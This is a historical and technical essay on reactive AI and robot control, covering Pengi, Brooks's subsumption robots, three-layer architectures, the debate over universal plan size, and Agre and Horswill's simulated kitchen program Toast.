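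Pengi stores no goal formula. By the STRIPS test of whether replacing a piece of data redirects the behavior, the closest thing it has to an explicit goal is the position of marker 1. If the marker moves to another bee, Pengi attacks or avoids that one. But the marker only identifies a target and does not describe an outcome. Chapman would have had to rewire Pengi to make it protect the bees or push the cubes into a neat row, because no arrangement of the markers would produce either behavior.

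An observer can still say that Pengi is trying to win, and Agre and Chapman themselves write that its activity is directed toward "particular concrete goals", such as killing certain bees and staying clear of others. In the terms used for the thermostat, these are as-if goals. They closely match the designers' purpose because the designers chose each circuit to help the penguin win. Agre says that Pengi does not understand what it is doing, and that no computer has ever had any significant understanding of what it was doing.

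### Plans as something to interpret

Agre and Chapman still thought plans could be useful. If Pengo were harder, they write, Pengi might sometimes have to consult a plan. In *What are plans for?* they distinguish two accounts of how an agent would use one. The first treats a plan as a program, which the agent simply runs. The second treats it as a communication, so using it is more like following directions from another person, and the agent has to work out what the directions mean in the circumstances.

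They give four reasons to doubt the first account. Chapman had proved in 1987 that constructing such plans is computationally intractable in general, and the problem gets harder as descriptions of actions become more realistic. Other agents and events disrupt plans in ways that a planner can't predict. A mechanical executive needs far more detail than a planner can supply. And the executive must connect the symbols in the plan with actual objects, which is easy if every block has a bar code but much harder with luggage at an airport.

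The second problem applies to good luck as well as bad. If you are going through the kitchen door to fetch a pen, your plan can include a check for a closed door, but it is unlikely to include one for a pen on a desk just outside.

To illustrate the second account, Agre gave three people who did not know the area brief directions from his Boston flat to the subway, about three blocks away. All three got there, although the directions left out a great deal. They mentioned Essex Street, which had no sign near where the walkers had to cross it, and omitted a fence the walkers had to go around. "Left up the hill" was enough to identify the right street because only one hill was visible from that corner.

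Agre and Chapman also videotaped pairs of people playing cooperative arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left at once. She might wait for a doorway, shoot a monster on the right before it could shoot her in the back, or go past the turning to pick up something valuable and then return. If the only turn was to the right, she might take it without comment, assuming her partner had misspoken. Neither player treated these responses as disobedience.

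This leads them to suggest that using one's own plan is much like following someone else's instructions, and that the ability to plan grows out of talking with others during shared activities. They had already argued in a 1986 paper, reprinted on the website Meaningness, that abstract reasoning is "emergent from, or parasitic upon, concrete activity". The tapes and the walk to the subway are good evidence about instructions between people but much weaker evidence about private plans, and Agre and Chapman call their claim about private plans a hypothesis.

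Their account also moves much of the difficulty from the plan to its user. Directions can be short because the person receiving them knows how to cross a street, recognize a subway station and ignore a driveway. Neither Shakey's executive nor Pengi had anything like this knowledge.

### Sonja and Agre's later assessment

Chapman's next program, Sonja, addressed a small part of this problem. It also plays a video game, but it accepts instructions from a person during play, so Chapman (1990) presents it as a contribution to computational linguistics as well as to the theory of activity. A person could influence what Sonja did next without rewiring it, whereas someone watching Pengi chase the wrong bee had no way to tell it so. Sonja's instructions have some features of explicit goals, because the program consults them when choosing its actions and a person can replace them, even if the program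 has to interpret them in light of the current state of the game.

A few years later, Agre questioned how much of an alternative the earlier programs had been. He concluded that nobody trained in AI could break completely with its methods, because they would carry the field's habits into whatever they built. Colleagues could always describe a new program as having knowledge and executing plans, and they would be partly right. He wanted researchers to examine these inherited assumptions as part of their technical work, which he called a critical technical practice.

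The colleagues' criticism had some merit when it came to Pengi's view of the board. Deictic representation was meant for an agent that perceives things from its own position, but Pengi sees the whole game from above, and the "I" in the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking refers to the penguin. In the thesis, Agre responds to the objection that the image on the screen is itself a world model. He argues that an image, unlike a model, depends on where the viewer is, but concedes that Pengi is always in the same place. "Nothing is ever behind it," he writes, so the game never tested whether an agent could manage without a model when part of its world was out of sight.

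## Brooks's robots built from layers of behavior, and what robot builders did next (1986–2026)

Pengi had a full view of its world, but a robot in an office has sensors that cover only part of the room and are often wrong, and people walk about while it works. *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks 1987) recounts how Rodney Brooks's group at MIT started building robots for such places in January 1985. Earlier mobile robots, including Shakey, followed the planning model's chain of sensing, modeling, planning and acting. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks complains that one pass through this chain could often take one to five minutes, or longer. A designer also had to build some version of every part before the robot could do anything.

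In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divides the work by behavior instead, into eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids touching things, at level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. At level 3 it builds maps and plans routes, and at level 6 it makes and executes plans for changing the world. The engineer builds a complete controller for level 0, debugs it, and never alters it again, then adds each further level as a new layer of control on the working robot.

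Brooks thus originally intended to include planning, although several levels up. Erann Gat, a roboticist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, similarly writes in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) that the 1986 paper ostensibly presents its design as a compatible extension of the older scheme. Brooks took a harder line in his papers of 1990 and 1991.

### Modules, wires and overrides

A layer consists of small modules that send each other messages over fixed connections, which Brooks calls wires. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a few named states and has rules for moving between them. The modules can also store a few values and wait for a set time. No module Brooks had written by 1986 needed more than eight states.

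The Avoid module, which steers the robot around obstacles, has four states. In the first, it waits for both a heading and a measure of how strongly nearby obstacles repel the robot. In the second, it combines them into one direction of travel. In the third, it checks whether the resulting movement is large enough to act on, and returns to the first state if not. In the fourth, it sends a command for the movement and returns to the first state.

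The modules share no memory and do not acknowledge messages. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new message can overwrite one the module hasn't used yet. Brooks says this happens quite often. It does little harm as long as fresh readings keep arriving.

A higher layer influences a lower one through extra wires, which can act in two ways:

- **Suppression** acts on a module's input. A message on the extra wire blocks the usual messages for a short time and takes their place.
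- **Inhibition** acts on a module's output. A message on the extra wire blocks whatever the module sends for a short time, and nothing replaces it.

Brooks named the design the subsumption architecture because higher layers take over the roles of lower layers by overriding their signals, while the lower layers keep running. In a later version, described in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), the clock on most of his robots ticked about every 0.04 seconds and an override lasted two ticks, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it broke down, the layer below would regain control within about a tenth of a second.

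### Allen's three layers

The group's first robot, Allen, was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high. Twelve sonars in a ring around its body gave twelve distance readings every second. A separate computer did most of the processing.

The lowest layer, avoid, treats each object that the sonars detect as pushing the robot away, with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The total push is

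*F* = −Σ *u*ᵢ / *d*ᵢ², summed over all detected objects *i*,

where *d*ᵢ is the distance to an object and *u*ᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing toward it. An object one meter away therefore pushes four times as hard as an object two meters away. When the total is large enough, a module called Runaway sends the robot off in the direction of *F*. Another module, Collide, sends a halt signal whenever there is something directly ahead. It does this whether or not the robot is moving, since the signal has no effect on a robot that is standing still.

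With only this layer running, Allen finds an open space and stays there until somebody approaches. Two people can herd it through a doorway or between rows of disk drives. Keeping its distance from people is an as-if goal. An observer would naturally attribute it to Allen, but no module contains a description of people or of being far from them.

The second layer, wander, produces a new random heading about every ten seconds. This layer's Avoid module, described above, adds the heading to the force *F* from the layer below, and its commands suppress those from Runaway. The halt signal works as before.

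The third layer, explore, starts when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It inhibits wandering so the robot stays in place while it looks for somewhere to go. Brooks wanted this layer to find open corridors with a pair of cameras, but the vision program was unfinished in 1986, so he used a sonar routine instead. It usually picked the most distant point in the room.

A module called Pathplan receives this target as an angle and a distance. It sends headings to Avoid instead of the random ones, and estimates the robot's progress from how its wheels turn. When the robot is close enough to the target, Pathplan stops, and Allen goes back to wandering.

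### What happens when someone steps into its path

Suppose Allen is heading for a point five meters ahead and somebody walks in front of it. Allen moves in steps, each a turn followed by a straight run, and it ignores new headings during a step. The collide module therefore acts first, halting the run when it detects an object directly ahead. Allen can then accept another heading.

Pathplan's heading is still straight ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that this heading has a strength of 1. The person has walked on a little and is now one meter away, 30 degrees to the left, pushing with a strength of 0.5. This push has a backward part of 0.43 and a rightward part of 0.25. Avoid adds the push to the heading, which leaves 0.57 forward and 0.25 to the right, so the robot sets off about 24 degrees to the right of its original line.

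After one meter in this direction, Allen is about 0.9 meters forward and 0.4 meters to the right of its original line. Pathplan calculates the remaining distance and sets a new heading about 6 degrees to the left of that line. The robot then drives straight to its target unless the person is still nearby, in which case Avoid adds a new push and bends the path again.

The pathplan module receives no information about the person. It detects only that the robot has strayed, and would correct for a chair in the same way. The avoid module's only record of the destination is the latest heading. The detour results from the two modules acting together, and neither computes it. Brooks reports that the physical robot still reached its target when people got in the way, even if it had to squeeze between obstacles.

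Shakey's designers had also tested their robot in a changing world, but with far fewer changes. According to *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), a "gremlin" would secretly move a block, usually about once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not detect the movement, but might later find the block in a different place.

Allen's method characteristically failed when faulty sonar readings led the robot to choose a target behind a wall. The robot would usually reach a place where the pull of the target and the push of the wall nearly canceled out, so the avoid layer issued no command and the robot stopped. After a few seconds, the explore layer detected that the robot was idle and looked for another target. This recovery works well if any distant point will do, but it would not help a robot that had to reach the room behind the wall.

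### What Brooks rejected

Pathplan's target, an angle and a distance, is an explicit goal, since changing those values would send the robot somewhere else. Brooks writes that the module "takes a goal specification". He calls it a planner, though it keeps correcting the robot's course rather than searching for a sequence of actions as STRIPS did.

Five years later Brooks described his position in terms that seem to rule this out. He wrote, "I reject explicit representations of goals within the machine" (quoted in Jordanous 2020, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*). In the same passage he protests that critics wrongly accused him of forbidding all representation of the world. He allows "representations which are partial models of the world". He considers complete internal models impossible to obtain and "not at all necessary for agents to act in a competent manner"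 (*Intelligence Without Reason*).

Brooks still wanted robots to have purposes. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* he writes that a system "has to express all its goals and desires as physical action". On this view, a robot's purpose is implicit in the behaviors its designer built in and in how those behaviors interact with the world, so the robot need not store a statement of it. He says his own robots' behavior looked goal-directed, although it came from simpler behaviors that were not.

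Brooks also required a robot to pursue several goals at once, "some conflicting." His 1986 example is a robot inspecting a railroad track. When it hears a train, getting off the track becomes far more important than inspecting the next ten ties, but it must still keep its balance while it gets off. In a subsumption robot, each layer can work on its own goal all the time. The designer's wiring determines which layer controls the motors, so the robot does not have to choose one goal in advance. It also does not have to assign each goal a numerical value, as an objective-maximizer would.

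Brooks was willing to include a map in a later robot, Toto. Maja Mataric built the map from active modules. Whenever Toto reached a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, an unused module came to represent it and formed links to the modules for neighboring places. A person could choose a destination by pressing buttons on the robot. Activation then spread from the destination's module along the links and directed the robot's movements, without any part of the network computing a complete route.

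By the test used for STRIPS, the choice of button gives Toto an explicit goal, and its network is a model of part of its world. But Toto has no central store that holds the map and the goal as data for a general-purpose planner. Brooks makes the same distinction in his survey *New Approaches to Robotics*, where he claims that recent robots had used "representations, expectations, plans, goals, and learning" without central representations of the traditional kind.

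The robots support this more careful claim well. They support the sentence about explicit goals much less, since both Allen and Toto used stored targets to reach particular places. Brooks may have meant symbolic formulas like those in STRIPS, which his robots did not use. But a stored angle and distance can direct a robot toward an outcome just as a formula can, though it can describe only a small range of outcomes.

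### What the robots achieved

When the 1986 paper appeared, the robot Allen had spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. It had not hit anything, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". He said he wanted to build robots that could survive for days, weeks or months without human help. By November 1987, Flynn and Brooks reported four working robots and three layers of behavior running on Allen.

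The approach also needed little computation. Tom and Jerry were toy cars whose three layers of behavior fit on a single chip with 256 logic gates. The top layer drove the car toward anything that moved, and the collision reflex in the bottom layer stopped it just short. The car appeared to follow moving objects at a short distance, though no layer was designed to do that.

Genghis, a six-legged walking robot, weighed about a kilogram and had 57 finite state machines. The first layers made it stand up and then walk without any sensing. Further layers used force measurements to adjust to rough ground and lift the legs over obstacles, and whiskers to raise the feet in time to clear them. The last layers detected infrared radiation from people. They let the robot walk only when somebody was present and changed how far particular legs swung back according to where the radiation came from, so Genghis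 followed people around. It had no central record of its position, and no leg had a central controller.

Brooks attributes the robot's robustness on rough ground to this distributed control. He may be right, but he reports no trial comparing it with a walking robot that has a central model. In *New Approaches to Robotics* he concedes that such systems are hard to evaluate, and that no mobile robot working in a more general setting, such as an ordinary office, had yet matched everything Shakey did. Shakey had needed bare rooms, careful lighting and painted blocks, but under those conditions it could carry out a typed goal.

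Herbert was meant to come closer to useful work by wandering through the offices, finding soda cans on people's desks and taking them to a collection point. Brooks planned about 14 layers for it. In November 1987 it could avoid obstacles and follow walls, and its builders were about to add the arm to the control system. Jonathan Connell then programmed 15 behaviors for the arm alone.

These behaviors sent each other no messages. The routine for finding cans drove the robot until its arm was lined up with one, but did not signal to the arm that a can was there. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed when an object broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the arm then pulled back. If somebody put a can between the fingers, Herbert took it in the same way. Brooks presents this as an advantage of having no stored expectation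 about what should happen next, because the robot could use a lucky accident as easily as it could react to an obstacle. Pengi made similar use of a well-placed ice cube.

Brooks writes that Connell programmed Herbert to "steal empty soda cans" from desks. He reports that the robot had demonstrated parts of this task, namely navigation, recognizing objects that resembled cans, and finding and picking up a can in front of it. According to Gat, Herbert was very unreliable, and there is no record of it ever completing the whole task without a fault. Gat had produced a rival design, so he had some motive to criticize Herbert, and a missing record does not prove that the robot never succeeded. But he also calls its abilities impressive by the standards of 1998 and says that no other subsumption robot had matched them.

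### Why the layers were hard to extend

Gat suspects that subsumption had reached its limits because it gave engineers no good way to manage complexity. He quotes a 1991 experimental report by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, whose main complaint was that the architecture was not modular enough. Because upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, a small change to a low-level behavior or to the vehicle could force them to redesign the whole controller.

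Hartley and Pipitone had also tried to let behaviors communicate through the world, as Herbert's did, but this helped in only a few cases. Similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Herbert's rule for the arm could fail in this way, because stopped wheels may mean that the robot has lined itself up with a can, or only that it is waiting for somebody to pass. Other sensors can distinguish these cases, but the designer has to anticipate each one. Hartley and Pipitone added that it was sometimes artificial to call one behavior higher than another, and that the lower one should occasionally override the higher.

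This complaint is compatible with Brooks's experience with Genghis, whose builders added each new ability without altering the existing network. Brooks was adding layers on top of a stable base, while the complaint is about what happens when the base has to change. He had already made some allowance for the problem in the programming language he described in 1990, which groups modules into behaviors whose interiors are closed to other behaviors. In the same paper, he lists how to make more than about a dozen behaviors work together productively among the problems still to be solved.

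### Putting a planner back on top

Gat's own early robot, Tooth, suggests that the trouble lay partly in the overrides. Tooth, a small machine completed in 1989, searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb. It also had layers, but a higher layer gave input or advice to a lower one instead of replacing its results. Gat reports that Tooth and a similar outdoor robot, Rocky III, ran many dozens of trials without failing. He grants that the comparison with Herbert favors them, because Herbert had the harder job of finding cans by vision.

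One serious drawback of Tooth and Rocky III was that nobody could change their task without rewriting the control program. The engineers had built the purpose into the behaviors, giving up the replaceable goal that STRIPS had.

At least three groups found similar solutions at about the same time, working more or less independently. One of the solutions came from Connell, who had programmed Herbert. Each design had three components, for which Gat's names are the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator:

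| Component | What it does | Stored information |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall | As little as possible, and only briefly |
| Sequencer | Selects which loops to run and responds when they fail | Memories of what has happened |
| Deliberator | Plans and does other slow computations | Predictions of what will happen |

Gat justifies this division by the risks of stored information. A plan or world model goes out of date when the world changes, which is why Brooks preferred to keep sensing and liked to write that "the world is its own best model." But sensors can also mislead. A sonar pulse that hits a smooth wall at an angle can bounce away and never return, so the wall seems to have vanished. A robot without memory may then drive into the wall, but one that has stored its last few readings can infer that the wall is probably still there.

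Each component needs to cope with failures in the others. No one can write a behavior that always works on a real robot, so Gat asks that the controller detect its own failures. The sequencer can then try something else. The sequencer should never have to wait for the planner, because the robot may change behaviors several times before the planner produces an answer.

Unlike Shakey's executive, the sequencer contains many of the procedures that a brief instruction leaves out. Gat took the idea from the way people follow concise instructions in all sorts of circumstances, citing Suchman, and Agre and Chapman. Their account of plans, which they had offered as a criticism of planning systems, thus helped make planning work on robots.

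A robot named Alfred shows how the components work together. At a 1993 competition, it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had an accurate map of the maze but did not know its position on the map. The controller made it follow a wall, and the sequencer recorded the order of the turns. The deliberator compared this record with the map until only one position matched, and then planned routes from there. Alfred was the only robot to finish the event, though it had no sensor for coffeepots and somebody had to tell it when it was near one. Both of the deliberator's searches were trivial by the standards of AI. Gat counts this in favor of the design, since the lower components had left the deliberator with an easy problem.

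Brooks was unimpressed by such combinations. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he compared them to the "horizon effect" in chess programs, which can push a loss beyond the last move they examine without preventing it. He thought the reactive part improved performance a little, but the reasoning part would still reach its old limits somewhat later. Some colleagues supposed that he was exaggerating to shift opinion and that he privately accepted that robots needed both. He denied this and wrote that his approach could "cover the whole story", including human intelligence, though he added that this was an empirical question.

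Evidence from the next few years went against Brooks, at least for robots that had to do more than one job. By 1998 Gat was calling the three-layer design the de facto standard. But the evidence doesn't support a return to the planning model either. Tooth was reliable before anyone gave such robots a planner, and the upper components added to its successors mainly let people assign them different tasks.

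### Slow models above fast learned controllers

Several leading robot systems of 2025 divided the work similarly, but with trained neural networks in place of most of the handwritten modules. Helix, which the humanoid-robot company Figure announced in February 2025, has two networks. According to Figure, the larger one interprets camera images and a request in ordinary language seven to nine times a second. It passes the result, as a set of numbers, to a much smaller network that controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

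Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, uses two models. One breaks a request into steps and passes each step in words to the other, which produces the movements. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence in April 2025, uses a single network for both jobs. The network first produces a short description of the next sub-step, such as picking up a plate, and then the motor commands for it.

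These systems are closer to Gat's design than to Brooks's, because the slower model gives the faster controller something to work toward and does not normally replace its output. The request is also an explicit goal, since a person can change it and get different behavior from the same trained networks. How much the behavior can change depends on what the training covered. The controller learns its skills largely from examples of people operating robots, so its designers don't have to write rules stating what each small movement is for.

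Brooks remains skeptical of the current humanoids, mainly because of their hands. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argues that companies are trying to teach manipulation from data that contain almost no information about touch, although people depend on the many touch sensors in their hands. Learning succeeded with speech and images, he writes, partly because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare the right data, and nobody has done the same for touch. He expects robot hands to remain far less capable than human ones for many years. He argued in the 1980s that intelligence depends on a body and its sensors, and he now uses that argument to criticize the data used to train controllers, where he once used it to criticize planners.

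## How large a controller without planning must be (1987–1997)

The builders of Pengi, Allen and Herbert decided in advance what each machine should do in each kind of situation, then wired in the responses by hand. Marcel Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, used a planner to choose the responses. Much like STRIPS, it started from a goal and a set of action descriptions, but it assumed no particular starting state and chose a reaction for every situation it could anticipate. A robot with the resulting plan, which Schoppers called a universal plan, looks up its present situation and takes the action stored there.

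The planner uses the goal to build the universal plan, and the robot can then follow the plan without referring to the goal again. Giving the robot a different goal requires building another universal plan.

Matthew Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that most universal plans would be far too large to build. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, so "stop and think" does not count as an action.

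### Ginsberg's count

Suppose a robot has *n* sensors, each of which reads yes or no. Together they can show 2^*n* different situations. If the robot has *k* options in each situation, the number of universal plans is

*k*^(2^*n*).

With three sensors and a single decision, whether to act or wait, there are 8 situations and 2^8 = 256 plans. With 20 sensors, there are 1,048,576 situations and 2^1,048,576 plans.

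Ginsberg compares this with the number of circuits that an engineer could build. A logic gate has two yes-or-no inputs, which can occur in four combinations, so there are 2^4 = 16 types of gate. In a circuit of *g* gates, each input can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors, and so can the signal that tells the robot to act. The number of different circuits is therefore at most

16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1).

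For 20 sensors, this gives:

| Gates in the circuit | Circuits, at most | Share of all universal plans they can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2^24,000 | less than one in 2^1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | about 2^1,012,000 | less than one in 2^36,000 |
| 31,000 | about 2^1,049,000 | the count no longer rules out covering them all |

Almost every universal plan for 20 sensors needs at least about 31,000 gates. With 30 sensors, the figure rises to about 20 million. This growth occurs even when the plan's output is a single yes-or-no decision, so making the robot's movements less precise would not prevent it.

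The calculation assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur, and that the readings contain enough information to determine the right action. It does not rule out that some particular plans are small. For example, if one sensor reported "you should take action 1 now", a single wire could implement the plan. Ginsberg complained that Schoppers had given no reason to expect that the plans robots need would be small.

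He gave several examples to suggest that they are not. One was stacking nine blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks can form a single stack in 9! = 362,880 orders, and there are more arrangements with several stacks. Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but only by giving the robot special sensors, including one for how much of the word it had already built. Another example was chess, where moving one piece by a square can change which move is best.

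Schoppers illustrated his idea with a baby who wanders around knocking over the robot's blocks. Ginsberg replies that he himself would soon tire of putting the same block back. He might instead carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, perhaps depending on whose baby it was.

Ginsberg classified Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes picks an action unrelated to the goal. He found this reasonable for a video game but too restrictive for tasks in which an agent can do better by thinking longer, because such a controller cannot use the extra time.

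### Chapman's answer in 152 gates

Chapman replied that the count is about arbitrary functions and so applies to any computation. By the same reasoning, vision would need a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because most combinations of pixels never occur and a visual system can sort the rest into categories with fairly little computation. Ginsberg had made a similar argument himself. He noticed that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so the count might seem to rule out planning too, and he answered that planning can succeed because the world behaves predictably.

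Chapman also pointed out that Pengi has some memory, in the positions of its visual markers, so it can respond differently to identical sensor readings. For this reason he denied that Pengi was a reactive system.

In a day, he wrote a program called Blockhead that solves the fruitcake problem in a more general form. It copies whichever stack of lettered blocks is farthest to the right. Like Pengi, it has a simulated visual system and a central circuit, in this case of 152 gates. It works as follows:

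1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down until it reaches the table, and moves it back up one block. It then jumps the marker to the right until there is nothing farther right, which leaves it on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. It asks the visual system for a block with the same letter and puts a second marker there.
3. It moves a third marker up from that block to the top of the pile. If the second and third markers are in the same place, the block is clear. Otherwise it puts the top block on the table and checks again.
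4. It adds the clear block to the new stack, whose top it follows with another marker.
5. It moves the first marker up one block. If the marker is now over empty space, the copy is complete, and if not, Blockhead returns to step 2.

Chapman shows Blockhead solving a problem with 45 blocks, which he says can be in 45!, or about 10^56, configurations. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. Its circuit can be small because most differences between the configurations do not affect what Blockhead does. For example, when it digs out a block, it only has to detect that something is on top, not identify which blocks are there.

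The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which reads block positions directly from the program's data and can search 45 blocks for an "e" in one operation. Ginsberg could have complained, as he did about Nilsson's sensors, that the difficult work had moved into perception. But operations such as "jump to the next object" would be useful for many tasks, and Chapman cites psychological evidence that human vision has most of them. Blockhead is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that a huge number of situations requires a huge controller.

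Blockhead is much weaker evidence about useful tasks in general. No move can spoil an attempt to copy a stack, because an unwanted block can always go on the table. Blockhead never has to compare the distant consequences of two moves, as a chess player does. Chapman called it a "trivial system" for a "trivial problem". He also conceded that Pengi was specific to its game, did not improve with practice and could not recognize some kinds of new situation, though he hoped that programs able to learn would overcome these limits.

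He accepted that many tasks require plans, but he thought planning took so much computation that adding a planner to a reactive system would be useless. The three-layer robots of the next few years showed that this was too pessimistic. Planners also improved. A decade later, *Recent Advances in AI Planning* (Weld, 1999) described one that found a plan of 105 actions in six minutes, in a world with 10^16 possible states.

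### Storing answers or computing them

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends the size of universal plans. A cache stores results so that a computer does not have to work them out again. A universal plan takes up more memory than a planner but responds faster, and Schoppers thought that this justified its size and that Ginsberg had put too much weight on saving memory. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) opens with a point Ginsberg believed all three could accept, that plans covering every situation differ from caches that keep earlier planning results for only some situations.

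In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), Schoppers objects that the count treats sensor readings as independent, which they rarely are. If one block is on top of another, for instance, the lower block cannot also be clear. He reports that a world of *N* blocks has roughly *N*^*N* states, while his universal plans for it grow only in proportion to *N*^3. For nine blocks, *N*^*N* is about 387 million and *N*^3 is 729, although *N*^3 describes how the plans grow, not their actual size. He attributes the slower growth to variables, which let one rule apply to any block. Pengi and Blockhead get a similar benefit from their markers.

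These replies show that some worlds have small universal plans. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström proved, under a standard assumption, that others do not. They required very little of a universal plan. It had to suggest only actions that are possible in the current state, recognize when it has reached the goal, and reach it in a finite number of steps whenever the goal is reachable. They also required it to be small and fast, meaning that its size and the time it takes to choose an action grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description.

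For some planning problems, no universal plan can meet all these conditions unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard computational problems. Most specialists believe that the classes do not collapse into one another, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the conjecture that P does not equal NP. The theorem covers any way of encoding the plan, including Schoppers's variables.

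A controller can easily meet the limit on memory or the limit on time without meeting both. A complete table may be enormous, but if an engineer arranges it as a tree of yes-or-no questions, the robot can choose an action after answering at most one question for each basic fact about the world. A small program can instead find the shortest plan from the current state, take the first step, discard the rest and start again. This program uses little memory but may be very slow.

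The plan has to be the shortest one. Jonsson and Bäckström show this with an abstract example in logical symbols, which can be illustrated with a robot that needs only to switch on a lamp in a room with a radio. Suppose that when the radio is on, the robot's plan is to turn it off and then switch on the lamp, and that when the radio is off, its plan is to turn it on and then switch on the lamp. Either plan would work if carried out in full, but a robot that forgets its plan after each step will turn the radio on and off forever.

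The paper's definition of a universal plan includes a planner that runs again at every step. The theorem rules out a general way to avoid both the storage and the computation at once.

In one example of the problems in their proof, a robot has 20 switches and can permanently set each one to on or off. It must meet every condition on a list, where each condition has a form such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". With 20 switches there are at most 64,000 possible conditions of this form, and the same controller has to handle any list drawn from them. Finding settings that satisfy such a list is a standard hard problem known as 3SAT. A small, fast controller that always succeeded would solve 3SAT in a modest number of steps, which would make the hierarchy collapse.

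The example works only if the switch settings are permanent. If the robot could flip the switches back, a simple controller could try all 2^20 combinations (about a million) one after another, which would be slow but require no planning. With permanent switches, the robot has to choose correctly the first time.

Jonsson and Bäckström report that Bart Selman proved in 1994, under a similar assumption, that for some goal in the blocks world no small, fast universal plan always produces the shortest sequence of moves. Blockhead does not contradict this, because it takes whichever matching block its visual system finds and may dig one out from under a heap when an identical block is already clear.

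Both theorems cover worst cases and do not show how often a robot in an office or kitchen would meet one. Jonsson and Bäckström warn against reading their result too negatively and still expect universal plans to be useful in rapidly changing surroundings. They also show that if a program can find shortest plans quickly for some class of problems, a small, fast universal plan exists for that class.

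### Why a kitchen is easier

Agre and the computer scientist Ian Horswill studied what makes everyday tasks easier than these worst cases. In *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997), they use "lifeworld" to mean an environment described in terms of the customary activities in it. A cat and a person may share a kitchen but live in different lifeworlds, because a cupboard or a ball of yarn matters to them in different ways.

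People arrange lifeworlds so that they have less to work out. Nobody can see whether a surgical instrument is sterile, for example, so hospitals keep clean instruments in wrappers and treat anything in the trash as dirty. Staff routinely wash their hands and disinfect the rooms, whether or not a particular patient needs it, so that they don't have to judge the risk of infection each time they touch something.

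Agre and Horswill illustrate their analysis with Toast, a program that plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. At each clock tick, it picks an item it is already cooking and looks up the next action in a table. If the action requires tools, it chooses some of the right type. If the tools are clean, it carries out the action, and if not, it cleans one of them. Toast stores no plan and no model of the kitchen, because it can see everything it needs for the next choice.

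In one run, it had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table, and then clean up. It beat the eggs and put butter in a pan. While the butter melted it started the toast, and while the bread was in the toaster it began to set the table. It returned to the omelette when the butter was ready, then mixed pancake batter between folding the omelette and flipping it. After 102 ticks, it had served everything, washed the dishes and turned off the burners. This schedule resulted from which items happened to be ready at each moment, though a planner could have produced the same one in advance.

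The orders are explicit goals, because Toast stores them and a customer can change what it cooks by ordering something else. Toast therefore has goals that people can replace, but it chooses its actions without planning, at least for dishes on its menu.

### Materials, tools and memory on the counter

Agre and Horswill explain Toast's success with a formal model. An environment is a set of states and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. A policy assigns an action to every state. This is the same mathematical object as Ginsberg's universal plan, but they use it to describe what an agent does, without assuming that the agent stores it. They then look for features of the kitchen that let a very simple mechanism produce the policy.

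Materials, such as eggs, go through a fixed sequence of states. An egg starts fresh and can then be broken, beaten, cooked and burnt. In each state only one action moves it forward, so the cook never has to choose between ways to continue. Tools, such as forks, can always be cleaned without affecting anything else, so a dirty fork may delay an action but cannot make a dish impossible.

The objects are also largely independent of each other. Ten eggs with five possible states each, and ten forks that are either clean or dirty, can be in 5^10 × 2^10 = 10 billion combinations. But Toast needs only the five states of an egg and the two states of a fork, because beating one egg does nothing to the next. Agre and Horswill express this independence with a map π, which takes a state of the whole kitchen and keeps only one egg and the tools for it. For an action *a* in this small kitchen and the corresponding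 action *a*′ in the full kitchen, they require that

π(*a*′(*s*)) = *a*(π(*s*)) for every state *s* of the full kitchen.

The equation means that beating the egg and then ignoring everything else gives the same result as ignoring everything else and then beating the egg. When it holds, a method that works in the small kitchen also works in the full one. The equation would fail if beating one egg sometimes cracked another. The tools can be ignored by the same kind of reasoning, since the cook can clean them whenever necessary. That leaves a single egg with one possible next step, and a table is enough to handle it.

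Toast still has to identify the egg it is working on. If it chose among the uncooked eggs at random, it might start more and more of them and finish none. An early version treated any egg that was no longer whole as one it was cooking. Later versions kept idle eggs in the refrigerator and used only those on the counter or in the pan, so the arrangement of the kitchen served as memory. This extends Agre's earlier idea of deictic representation, because Toast identifies "the egg I am cooking" by its location.

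The proofs depend on some assumptions that do not hold in real kitchens. One is that the cook can always wait without anything changing, which Agre and Horswill acknowledge is "not a trivial assumption". An omelette on a lit burner will burn if the cook is busy elsewhere. They write that people usually prevent such conflicts by having enough burners and bowls, and that real scheduling problems appear when someone cooks for more people than the kitchen can comfortably serve. They also note that people improvise in ways that a table of customary uses would not include, for instance by prying open a lid with the handle of a spoon.

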